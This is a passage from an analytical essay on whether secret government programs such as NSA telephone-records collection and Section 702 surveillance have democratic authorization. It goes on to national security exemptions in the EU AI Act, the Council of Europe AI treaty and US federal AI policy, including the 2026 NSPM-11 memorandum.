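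Whatever Clapper intended, his false answer went publicly uncorrected for almost three months. Committee members who knew it was false could not correct it without revealing classified information. Citizens who relied on the hearing would have been misinformed, and so worse off than those who had never heard of the subject. Clapper could have declined to answer in open session, which would have kept the secret without misleading anybody.

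### The leak and the vote that followed

On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published a FISA Court order that Snowden had leaked. The order, dated April 25, directed a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA all its call records every day. Further articles described the collection of emails and other messages under Section 702. The government confirmed both programs, and members of Congress could now argue about them in public.

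The House voted on the telephone program seven weeks later, on July 24. Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, had proposed an amendment to a defense spending bill that would have cut off money for bulk collection under Section 215. The House rejected it by 217 votes to 205, with large numbers from both parties on each side. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House in 2001, voted for the amendment. The White House had urged members to reject it because it was not the product of an "informed, open, or deliberative process," but the decision to start the program had not come from such a process either.

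This vote is the best evidence that an informed Congress might have approved the program all along, since a majority of the House knew what the NSA was doing and declined to stop it. Still, rejecting an amendment to a spending bill doesn't change what the law authorizes, and members may vote to keep a program running for now without endorsing how it began. The vote was also close, which makes it hard to claim that Congress's earlier silence reflected agreement.

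### Was it lawful, and did it work?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its report on January 23, 2014. Three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. They also rejected the argument that Congress had ratified the program by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. They wrote that no judicial opinion on the program's statutory basis existed then for Congress to adopt, and that most members of Congress could not read the orders that did exist. They added that treating renewal as approval would leave the public unable to know what the law was or to hold anyone responsible for it.

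Brand and Cook disagreed with the majority about the law. Both thought the government's reading of Section 215 was reasonable and noted that more than a dozen federal judges had accepted it. Brand thought the courts, not the board, should settle the legal question. She also rejected the idea that the public must know about an intelligence program, or the legal argument for it, before the program can be legitimate. Cook made a similar point about using a statute in ways that nobody has debated publicly. Even so, both joined the majority in recommending immediate limits, including a limit of two hops instead of three.

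The intelligence agencies had listed 54 counterterrorism successes for the two leaked programs, 12 of which involved the telephone records. The board examined all 12, with access to classified files, and its majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, but the NSA had discovered that plot by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The telephone records only supplied a number for a conspirator whom the FBI already knew about.

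Brand objected that an archive is valuable because it is ready for an attack that hasn't happened yet. Cook thought the records were also useful for ruling out leads, and the board found five cases in which they had helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. These benefits are real, but they fall far short of what the government had told the FISA Court. Walton let the program continue in 2009 partly because officials swore that it was vital. The judges could not check this claim independently, and the first outside body that could look at the files did not find results that supported it.

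In January 2014, President Barack Obama limited queries to two hops and asked that a FISA Court judge approve each seed in advance, but the collection continued as before. On the assumptions in the table, dropping the third hop would cut the reach of 300 seeds from about 128 million numbers to 1.7 million.

### The courts on ratification

Civil liberties groups had sued soon after the leak. In December 2013, in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, District Judge William Pauley held that the program was lawful and left it to the president and Congress to decide whether to run it. He relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*. In that 1979 case, the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, because they have already given them to the telephone company.

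The federal appeals court in New York reversed Pauley's decision on May 7, 2015. Lynch, who wrote the opinion, held that Section 215 did not authorize the program, so he did not rule on whether it was constitutional. His discussion of the 2010 and 2011 renewals is the part most relevant to who had authorized the program.

American courts usually presume that when Congress renews a law without changing it, Congress accepts how courts and agencies have interpreted it. They don't ask how many members had read the relevant decisions. Lynch accepted this rule but explained that it makes sense because the decisions are normally public. Citizens and interest groups can complain about a controversial interpretation to their representatives, who can then change the law. If nobody complains, that is at least some evidence of consent.

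Secrecy removes that evidence. Only a limited group of legislators understood the telephone program, the House committee had not shared the 2011 paper, and members of the public who would have objected did not know about the program. Lynch concluded that finding ratification in these circumstances "would ignore reality." He also gave a narrower reason that would have been enough by itself, which was that renewing a law cannot give it a meaning its words don't allow.

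Lynch wrote that he would expect such a large contraction of privacy to follow substantial debate and to appear in unmistakable language, both of which Congress was free to provide. He did not hold that Congress can never authorize secret surveillance or that every member must understand a program before a vote counts. Judge Robert Sack pointed out in his concurring opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al* that Congress could in effect overrule the court by passing a new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* observed that even a "clean" reauthorization, one without amendments, could now be considered ratification because the program was so widely known.

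The judges did not order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and they wanted to let Congress decide. The House passed the USA FREEDOM Act on May 13 by 338 votes to 88. Section 215 lapsed briefly on June 1. The next day the Senate passed the act by 67 votes to 32, and Obama signed it. The act banned bulk collection under Section 215. The telephone companies would keep the records, and the government would need a court order for records connected to a specific number or other identifier, up to two hops away.

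Congress gave the NSA 180 days to change systems. The civil liberties groups asked the appeals court to halt the collection in the meantime. Lawfare (2015) reported that the judges refused in October 2015 because the act authorized the collection until November 29. The court had found the same kind of collection unauthorized in May, but Congress had since debated it and voted to let it continue for a fixed period.

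In September 2020 a second appeals court, in California, reached the same conclusion about the original program. The case concerned four Somali immigrants convicted over $10,900 sent to a foreign terrorist organization in Somalia. By the oversight board's count, one of them, Basaaly Moalin, was the only previously unknown terrorism suspect whom the telephone records had arguably helped identify. The judges held that the collection had violated FISA and may have violated the Constitution, according to *United States v. Moalin* (2020), a summary on the legal website Justia. They still upheld the convictions, because the collection had not tainted the trial evidence. *Appeals Court* (2020), by EPIC, a privacy group that took part in the case, quotes the judges' finding that the program "exceeded the scope of Congress's [FISA] authorization."

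By then the program had been over for almost five years. Two appeals courts had found that Congress never authorized it under Section 215, but neither had stopped any of the NSA's collection. FISA Court judges, who had renewed the program 41 times by early 2015, did not adopt this view. The judge who approved the transition period in June 2015 wrote that he disagreed with the appeals court in New York.

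### Section 702 and the wiretapping before it

Bush's October 2001 order had also allowed the NSA to intercept without warrants the contents of international calls and emails, including those of people in the United States. FISA generally required a court order for such wiretapping. The administration argued that the president's constitutional powers, together with Congress's 2001 authorization of force against those responsible for the attacks, allowed him to proceed without one. The authorization did not mention surveillance.

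After The New York Times exposed the wiretapping in December 2005, Congress spent more than two years arguing about it. In January 2007 the administration put the surveillance under FISA Court orders, and that August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which relaxed the rules for six months. In 2008 Congress passed a longer-lasting law, the FISA Amendments Act, which created Section 702. The House approved it by 293 to 129 on June 20 and the Senate by 69 to 28 on July 9.

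The act legalized only part of what Bush had ordered. It allowed the government to keep collecting foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, even when an American was on the other end. It did not declare Bush's earlier orders lawful. Congress restated that FISA was the exclusive means for such surveillance, required a court order to target Americans overseas, and told inspectors general to investigate the old program. It also protected telephone companies from lawsuits for their past help, which made it much harder for courts to rule on whether the wiretapping had been legal.

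Section 702 has a far better claim to democratic authorization than the telephone program had before 2015. Legislators knew from press reports roughly what the bill would permit, the arguments on both sides were public, and each member's vote was on record. Obama, then a senator running for president, voted for the act after opposing immunity for the companies, and many of his own supporters criticized him for it, which they could do only because they knew what he had voted for.

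The oversight board drew a similar contrast in a second report, in July 2014, when it found that the statute clearly authorized the core of the Section 702 program and that the program had been valuable. In about 30 cases the board reviewed, information from Section 702 had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots. The board warned that some features, including searches for Americans' communications, came close to constitutional limits.

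The board also found that the NSA was collecting some messages that were neither to nor from a foreign target but contained the target's email address or a similar identifier. Congress had not publicly debated this practice in 2008. The board thought the statute could permit this "about" collection but acknowledged that this was not easy to tell from the text. The public therefore knew about the program in general but not about one of its more intrusive parts. The NSA stopped "about" collection in 2017, after disclosing that its analysts had broken the rules for searching the results, and Congress prohibited it in 2024.

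## When can a secret decision count as democratically authorized?

Voters can't approve the details of a secret program without ending the secrecy. If the NSA asked the public which foreign officials' phones to tap, the officials would change phones. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Thompson (1999) saw this as a general problem for democracy. He wrote that with some policies, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process." Chinen (2009) quotes this line at the start of *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, a study of intelligence secrets.

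Thompson argued that citizens can approve keeping a decision secret even when they can't approve the decision itself. He called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy." *Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) explains that this requires officials to admit that they keep secrets of a certain kind, give general reasons for doing so, and tell the public how they decide. For example, a town might vote to let its police use unmarked cars without learning which cars they are.

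Under such an arrangement, citizens give their approval over time. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) distinguishes three moments: citizens decide how much openness to give up, officials act in secret, and citizens later find out what the officials did and judge it. The later judgment is essential to the arrangement because citizens who never find out can't correct a mistake in what they agreed to.

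### Secrets that nobody suspects

Thompson recognized that even this much publicity would defeat some policies. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If the government admitted only that it was considering covert action against some foreign leader, thousands of people would start guessing, including the prime minister's own spies. The CIA therefore has a reason to conceal that it is keeping a secret at all.

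Pozen calls this a *deep secret*, a term he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A *shallow secret* is one that people know exists, such as what Supreme Court justices say in their private conferences. Most state secrets fall somewhere in between. To judge a secret's depth, Pozen asks how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out. The sorts of people matter because a hundred CIA officers may all think alike, while a few Justice Department lawyers who hear of the plot may object that assassination is illegal. Timing matters because people who hear of the plot the day after the killing can no longer stop it. A secret that the executive shares with Congress and the courts, but not with the public, is in the middle of the range.

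Pozen accepts that officials have a real mandate when they follow the rules of a secrecy system that citizens voted for, but he doesn't think this can justify deep secrets. Mokrosinska's *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes Thompson's view that some secret policies "may well be ones to which citizens would consent if they had the opportunity." But officials who keep a deep secret have little evidence that citizens would consent, because testing this on outsiders would have made the secret shallower. Pozen also argues that citizens who agree in advance to policies they can never learn about, check or influence have given up governing themselves on those matters. He compares this to voting to give up the right to vote.

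The comparison may go too far. A patient who agrees to surgery under anesthetic lets the surgeon do whatever proves necessary, and few people would say she has surrendered control of her body. But she knows she is having an operation and roughly what it is for, and she can read the notes afterward, so her case supports Thompson's arrangement much better than it supports deep secrecy.

Pozen leaves room for one defense of a deep secret, that it may sometimes be a lesser evil in an emergency. A 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog responds that a government claiming emergency power to break the usual limits must be able to point to principles that permit doing so. Bush's surveillance orders show why this matters, because for years almost nobody outside the executive could question his repeated findings that the emergency continued.

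### Authorizing the rules instead of the decisions

Mokrosinska offers a more ambitious defense of secrecy, based on how laws bind people. A driver has to stop at a red light at three in the morning because the law requires it, even if stopping does no good. Philosophers call this kind of authority *content-independent*. People disagree about what is just, so they need a procedure that produces one set of rules for everyone, including those who think the rules are wrong. Citizens who authorize a government therefore authorize its procedures and the limits on its power, not each individual decision.

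Mokrosinska argues that if a decision's authority doesn't come from its content, it doesn't come from citizens' knowledge of that content either. On her view, citizens need to know only the decision's "pedigree," meaning that the right people made it by the right procedure. She is replying to Christopher Kutz, who argued that citizens can't authorize what the state won't let them know. Kutz also objected that a secret directive can't guide anyone's conduct. Mokrosinska answers that an order to intelligence officers has to guide only those officers.

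This explains why Section 702 surveillance doesn't lose its authorization merely because voters can't see the list of targets. But the argument is incomplete, because a government has authority only within limits, as Mokrosinska agrees, and somebody must be able to check that it stays within them. A football player accepts the referee's decisions whether or not they are correct, but he needs to see them to know that the referee is applying the rules of football. He would not accept a referee who made them in a locked room and announced only the final score. With the telephone records, even the pedigree was secret, because the public didn't know that a court had approved the collection or how it had interpreted the law.

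*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which is partly about power exercised through computer systems, rejects the idea more directly. It compares authorizing secret power to consenting to someone's actions without knowing what they are, and it makes publicity one of the conditions on which citizens hand over power. Mokrosinska could point to her own example of a person who asks a friend not to tell her the plans for her birthday party. That person's consent to not knowing seems valid, although she does know that the secret concerns a party.

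Mokrosinska's position is closer to her critics' than it first appears, because she defends only shallow secrets. Citizens can't hold anyone to account for a program whose existence they don't suspect. She allows that the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, may have been justified, just as breaking into a car may be justified to get an accident victim to a hospital. But she doesn't think the good purpose made the secrecy democratic. She thinks citizens can authorize a secret policy without Thompson's second-order publicity, but she requires something similar, because the public must at least know that such secrets exist.

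### Who checks the people who know?

Both Thompson and Mokrosinska rely on somebody to examine the secrets on the public's behalf. Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, argues that judges and lawmakers lack the relevant information and are poorly placed to judge how much harm a disclosure would do. Voters are in a worse position, since elections can't check officials when voters lack the information to judge them, as Sagar argued earlier in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*.

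A committee that gets the information has to work in secret, so the public has to trust the committee as well as the agency. The Claremont Review of Books quotes Sagar's conclusion that the executive has a "stranglehold" on national security information and that lawmakers will therefore rarely take the lead in uncovering what a president has concealed.

According to *Secrets and Leaks*, the CIA's review of Sagar's book, he considers leakers, with the help of the press, more effective than courts or Congress at finding questionable intelligence activities. The history of the NSA programs largely supports this view. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, alerted The New York Times to the warrantless wiretapping, and Snowden exposed the telephone program. Pozen suggests that deep secrets may be especially prone to leak because an official who objects has few colleagues to argue with. The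 NSA's misuse of its alert list is a counterexample to Sagar's view, since the government reported it to the FISA Court four years before Snowden's leak.

But leaks are usually illegal, and leakers are unelected. A leak can give voters the information they need to decide, but it can't authorize anything itself. Mokrosinska puts more hope in better committees, and cites Germany, where the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the body that oversees the intelligence services. This should make it harder for a government to use its spies against the opposition, but the few legislators who are briefed would still not be a majority of the legislature.

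### What general approval covers

A legislature that approves a type of power has also approved its ordinary uses, or it could never delegate anything. But it can be hard to decide which uses are ordinary, which Pozen calls the "problem of specification." During the Second World War, Americans expected their government to develop new weapons, but hardly anyone could have expected an atomic bomb. The bomb program therefore looks like a shallow secret if it is described as weapons development, but a deep secret if it is described as building an atomic bomb. Anyone defending a secret program can choose a description broad enough to make it sound expected, such as "looking for terrorists."

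One way to limit this is to ask whether the missing detail could have changed people's minds. Pozen suggests that Americans might have felt differently about declaring war if they had known what weapons could be used. The names of Section 702's foreign targets would probably change few votes. The government's use of Section 215 to collect nearly everyone's call records was different, because Congress banned the practice two years after it became public.

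A legislature's silence is weaker evidence of approval than a vote. It suggests consent only if members knew about the program and could have acted, which is why Judge Lynch would not infer approval from the renewals of 2010 and 2011. Each chamber created an intelligence committee to know secrets on its behalf, and legislators often delegate work to committees, so there is some case for treating the committee's acceptance as the chamber's. But the chambers asked these committees to oversee programs and draft bills, not to pass laws alone. Silence can also conceal disagreement. Rockefeller put his doubts in a private letter and Wyden could only hint at his, so most voters would not have seen either man as an opponent of the program he doubted.

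Voters can't approve a program they don't know about, though they can approve it once they find out. Their approval then authorizes what the government does from that point on, but it doesn't show that officials were entitled to act earlier on a guess about what voters wanted. Such guesses are unreliable. In July 2013, the House voted by a margin of 12 not to defund the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. In May 2015, it voted by a margin of 250 to ban bulk collection. An official trying in 2006 to predict what an informed Congress would decide could have made a good case for either outcome.

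The hardest question is whether electing a president authorizes what he later does in secret. Voters re-elected Bush in November 2004, three years into a wiretapping program that they would not hear about for another 13 months, so they can't have been approving the program itself. A defender could use Mokrosinska's argument that voters chose someone to fill an office that includes the power to act in secret. Pozen sets out some constitutional support for this view. The president is commander in chief, and a commander presumably has to be able to conceal military plans. But the only clause in the Constitution that mentions secrecy lets Congress withhold parts of its journal.

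The argument that an election authorizes a president's secret decisions works for those within the president's lawful powers, such as where to send a submarine, but it can't show that a decision is within those powers. Voters also elected the Congresses that passed and kept FISA, which required court orders for most wiretapping of this kind. If a presidential election authorized the president to ignore that law, it would cancel the authority of the legislators whom the same voters chose to write the laws.

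### Four steps of authorization

Two things therefore make a secret activity more or less authorized: how clearly a public law covers it, and how much the voters' representatives know about it. Together they suggest a scale with four steps, from the strongest authorization to the weakest:

1. A public law names the activity.
2. A public law covers the activity in general terms, and the legislature knows what the government does under it.
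3. The activity rests on a secret interpretation of the law that few legislators know.
4. The executive acts without the legislature's knowledge.

Democratic authorization drops most between steps 2 and 3. At step 2 voters can tell what kind of thing the government is doing and complain about it, but a secret interpretation prevents them from doing so. Thompson, Pozen and Mokrosinska disagree about why secrecy can be democratic, yet all three would have trouble finding democratic authority for an activity the public had no reason to suspect. Even step 2 doesn't guarantee that an activity is legal. Condon, a law professor, points out that a secret can hide illegal conduct even when everyone knows the secret exists.

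| Program and period | Step | Case for another step |
|---|---|---|
| Warrantless wiretapping, October 2001 to December 2005 | 4 | Step 3, because a few congressional leaders knew |
| Telephone records under Section 215, May 2006 to June 2013 | 3 | Step 2, because the executive briefed committees and offered many members a paper |
| Telephone records, June to November 2015 | 1 | Little, since Congress had openly allowed a final six months |
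| Section 702, from 2008 | 2 | Step 1 for its core; step 3 for "about" collection in its early years |

Pozen calls the secrecy of the 2001 wiretapping "remarkably deep." Bush's defenders could object that the program doesn't belong at step 4, since he had key members of Congress briefed and his lawyers relied on a public law, the 2001 authorization of force. But hardly any legislators knew how the lawyers were reading that law, so these points justify moving the program only up to step 3.

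Section 215's place is more open to dispute. Someone who thinks offering a briefing is enough could put the program at step 2, at least in the Senate, where every member could read the classified 2011 paper. But step 2 also requires a public law that covers the activity, and the courts disagreed about whether Section 215 did. In 2010, Pozen doubted that "secret laws" were usually very deep secrets, since the officials who enforce them have to know about them. That was true of the telephone program, but those who knew about it could not tell voters.

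Section 702 comes close to step 1, because the statute itself describes the surveillance of foreigners abroad. Step 2 seems to fit the program as a whole better, because classified procedures determined much of what the agencies could collect and search. "About" collection belonged lower, at least in 2008, because the public debate had missed it.

The scale fits some cases badly. Between June 2013 and June 2015, the public knew about the telephone program, but judges disagreed about whether any law allowed it. For much of the collection under Executive Order 12333, the intelligence committees may know about a program and Congress may fund it, although no public statute describes it. A finer scale would grade a program's legal basis and the legislature's knowledge of it separately.

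Authorization is thus a matter of degree, and secrecy lowers it but doesn't always remove it. The political theorist John Dunn, whom Chinen quotes, argued that a government weakens its claim to rule on its citizens' behalf as it tightens its control over their information. According to the reply to the legitimacy objection, many secret uses of AI have little or no democratic authorization. Secrecy alone doesn't establish this, because a secret use could be at step 2 and so have a good deal of authorization.

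Anyone who makes the reply therefore has to argue it separately for each program, and sometimes for each date. The NSA collected the same kind of telephone records at step 4 in 2001, step 3 in 2010 and step 1 in the autumn of 2015. Likewise, when the Pentagon's defenders say that elected officials have approved a classified use of AI, they would need to identify the law it rests on and show that legislators outside a small briefed group knew what the government was doing under that law.

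## Which public rules on AI exempt national security?

Most general rules on AI leave out classified uses, so they can't serve as public approval of such uses. A *national security exemption* is a clause that takes military, defense or intelligence uses out of a general rule on AI. The European Union's AI Act has one, and so do the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and the American government's rules for its own agencies. Some of these clauses exempt a purpose, while others exempt a type of computer system or a whole agency.

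### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans a few practices and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people by their faces from a distance. Article 2(3) excludes systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exclusion applies to any type of organization, including a private contractor working for an intelligence service.

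Under Recital 24, the part of the preamble that explains the exemption, a system with both civilian and national security uses falls only partly under the Act, although the word "exclusively" seems to imply that any civilian use would bring it entirely under the Act. If a company sells the same face-matching program to a police force and an intelligence service, it has to build and test the program to the Act's standards, because police work is not exempt. But the intelligence service can still use the program for national security without any of the duties that the Act puts on users.

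If the company had built the program for the intelligence service alone, the Act would not have applied. If the service later lent it to the police, even temporarily, the police would have to make sure it complied with the Act. If the company had instead sold it only to the police, an intelligence service that obtained a copy could use it for national security without complying with the Act.

The word "exclusively" therefore keeps more products than uses within the Act. An intelligence service that buys ordinary commercial software gets a product its maker had to test, but the Act gives no outsider a right to check how the service uses it. Such mixed cases will probably become more common. The White House (2024) expected in its October memorandum on AI and national security that general systems might take over many jobs that agencies had given to separate, custom-built tools.

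EU governments openly argued for this exemption. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted only military systems. The member states' governments added defense and national security to their version in December 2022. The European Parliament kept the narrower wording in its own version, but it accepted the wider exemption in the final deal and approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Digital rights groups, including Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, had campaigned against a blanket exemption because they feared that a government could escape even the Act's bans by calling a system a matter of national security.

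The EU's Court of Justice has partly limited that danger. In a 2020 case about phone and internet records, it held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties governments had imposed on telecommunications companies. EU law constrains what an intelligence service does with its own equipment much less.

Recital 24 justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules. For military uses, it adds that international law is a better framework for governing lethal force. The treaty argument is about who has the power to decide, which it leaves to the member states. Their intelligence laws and constitutions still apply to the exempted uses, as does the European Convention on Human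 Rights.

### The Council of Europe's treaty and a British alternative

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defense entirely. A country also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to its national security activities, but "with the understanding" that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes.

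This condition is probably hard to enforce. International human rights law already binds these countries, and a country that doesn't apply the convention to its intelligence services presumably won't report on them under it. Still, the governments that negotiated the text agreed that democratic limits apply to national security, though they declined to have those limits supervised under the convention.

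Britain has no general AI statute, but Part 4 of its Data Protection Act 2018 sets separate rules for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the country's domestic, foreign and signals intelligence services. One rule restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based entirely on automated processing. The services can set aside many of these rules where national security requires it, and a minister's certificate is conclusive evidence that it does. But a person directly affected by a certificate can appeal to a tribunal, and the data protection regulator publishes a record of certificates.

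The British Parliament wrote rules for the intelligence services but included an exemption. Voters can read what the services must do by default, which they can't do under the EU exemption. How much the British rules protect people depends on how often the services rely on their exemption, which outsiders can't easily tell.

### American rules for civilian agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Federal agencies instead follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The Biden administration issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

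Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a *national security system*. Federal law defines this as a computer system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or codes that protect national security. The definition also includes any other system that is critical to a military or intelligence mission or that the government keeps classified. Routine business software, such as payroll, doesn't count as mission-critical. M-24-10 left these systems to policies that the Defense Department and related agencies develop, according to Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

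In its summary of public comments on the draft of M-24-10, OMB (2024) acknowledged that a number of people found this definition too broad and worried about which systems an agency could exempt. The definition has limits, since an agency can't exempt its payroll system just by citing terrorism. But the agency that runs a system usually decides whether the definition covers it, and outsiders can hardly dispute that decision if they don't know the system exists.

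M-25-21 also exempts intelligence agencies entirely from its safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB encourages these agencies to follow the safeguards voluntarily. An AI program that screens job applicants at the CIA is therefore exempt even if it runs on an ordinary office computer. The Defense Department isn't exempt as a whole, so it has to apply the safeguards outside its national security systems.

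Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but these inventories leave out even more. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excuses the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and excludes any national security system in other agencies. Under the earlier M-24-10, the Defense Department had to collect information on its uses and report it in aggregate, according to Federal Budget IQ.

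Congress is responsible for part of this arrangement. The legal basis for the inventories is the Advancing American AI Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of a defense bill. OMB cites sections of the same act when it excuses the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from publishing AI strategies. But it cites no statute for leaving national security systems out of its safeguards, explaining in a footnote that other policies govern those systems.

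### What governs the exempt uses in the United States

From October 2024 to June 2026, the most important of those other policies was a National Security Memorandum, NSM-25, signed by President Joe Biden. Its detailed rules, including a list of prohibited uses of AI, were in a public companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Agencies could not use AI to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, or let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status.

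Some of these bans were weaker than they looked. The one with the word "solely" did not cover an agency that tracked protesters partly because of their speech and partly for another reason. The framework also banned using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was already illegal. Other provisions added to existing law. For example, agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

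For high-impact uses, an agency had to test the system under realistic conditions and assess its risks. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. A chief AI officer could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time, and agencies had to publish the number of waivers. Agencies also had to inventory their high-impact uses every year, but the inventory went to the president's national security adviser rather than to the public.

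The executive branch had written all of these rules for itself. The framework gave nobody a right to sue, and a committee of the National Security Council could amend it. President Trump ended it on June 5, 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance." He said that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The White House promised in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), to give soldiers and intelligence professionals the most advanced systems while ensuring responsible use.

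NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities." It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, but it doesn't list high-impact uses or itself require impact assessments. It ordered officials to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, or by early September. That policy was supposed to resemble M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate" and include reporting requirements, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

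NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, though Biden's memorandum had one too. OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems are jointly responsible for the new policy. Trump re-established that committee a week later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, and its members include representatives of the Pentagon and the NSA. Both agencies are therefore helping to write rules that they will have to follow.

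Experts disagree about how much changed in June. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes NSPM-11 for removing the framework's concrete protections and telling agencies little about how to respect constitutional rights without them. EPIC also objects to a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens," since many privacy and civil liberties protections also cover noncitizens. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he points out that both presidents held human commanders responsible for their use of AI. But he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

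Horowitz is right that the principle of human responsibility survived, but EPIC has the better argument about the rules, at least until the new policy is public. The 2024 framework listed specific uses that the president had forbidden even though the law might allow them. NSPM-11 contains few such prohibitions apart from its ban on ideological bias.

The exempted agencies still face other limits, including surveillance statutes. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomous weapons, which NSPM-11 ordered it to update, and the intelligence agencies have published principles of AI ethics. Contracts with AI companies may also contain limits. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from these contracts instead of statutes or regulations. She considers this a poor substitute for law because a contract binds only those who signed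 it and its limits may depend on what the vendor can technically control.

NSPM-11 makes such limits harder to obtain. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block their use of an AI system that their missions depend on, or disable or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. In June 2026, the administration withdrew the executive's published limits on itself and told agencies to resist some limits that vendors might set.

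### The same system in two agencies

Suppose an immigration agency buys a program that compares faces from airport cameras with a large collection of photographs. Under M-25-21, OMB presumes that identifying people this way in public places is high-impact. The agency must therefore test the program before using it and write an impact assessment that covers privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the program must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

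The agency must also describe the program in its public inventory, including the vendor's name, the problem the program is meant to solve and whether it involves personal information. Once the program is fully in use, the entry should show whether it was tested and whether people can appeal. The agency may withhold details that the law allows it to keep secret, but it may not do so to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. A traveler whom the program misidentifies should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate."

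Now suppose the CIA buys the same program to find suspected terrorists in footage from a foreign airport. None of these requirements applies.

| | Immigration agency, under M-25-21 | CIA, under the 2024 framework | CIA, since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | Testing, impact assessment and independent review | Testing and risk assessment, with independent review where practicable | Depends on a policy with no known public version |
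| Waivers | Chief AI officer can grant them; agency publishes a summary of each | Chief AI officer could grant them; public sees only totals | Depends on the same policy |
| Disclosure | Entry in a public inventory, with some details possibly withheld | Inventory of high-impact uses goes to the national security adviser | No entry in a public inventory |
| Appeal | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | For federal personnel only | No published procedure |

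If the immigration agency uses a text-analysis program only to summarize long reports, this is one of 20 common uses that OMB lets agencies report collectively instead of describing individually. If the agency uses the same program to monitor social media for law enforcement, OMB again presumes that the use is high-impact. Under the 2024 framework, the CIA's use of such a program would have been high-impact if, for instance, it significantly influenced whether analysts labeled someone a suspected terrorist. The public would not have found the CIA's use in an inventory, whether or not it was high-impact.

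The civilian safeguards also have gaps. An official can decide in writing that a system isn't really high-impact, and small pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. M-25-21 gives members of the public no new rights, so a traveler couldn't sue just because the agency skipped the assessment. But journalists and legislators can at least compare the inventory with what the agency is doing, whereas they would first have to learn that the CIA's program exists.

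The EU's rules draw a similar distinction between the two buyers. A police force using the program would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, though in a section the public can't see. An intelligence service using it only for national security would have neither duty.

### Have lawmakers approved what they exempt?

An exemption can be read as a public decision to leave the matter to the executive. The EU's exemption fits this reading fairly well, because governments proposed the wording in a published document, opponents campaigned against it, and members of the European Parliament approved it in a recorded vote. Congress also seems to have wanted a separate system for intelligence agencies. The defense law that contains the Advancing American AI Act also gives responsibilities to AI officials in national security agencies, in a section cited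 in the 2024 framework, so Congress did not simply overlook them.

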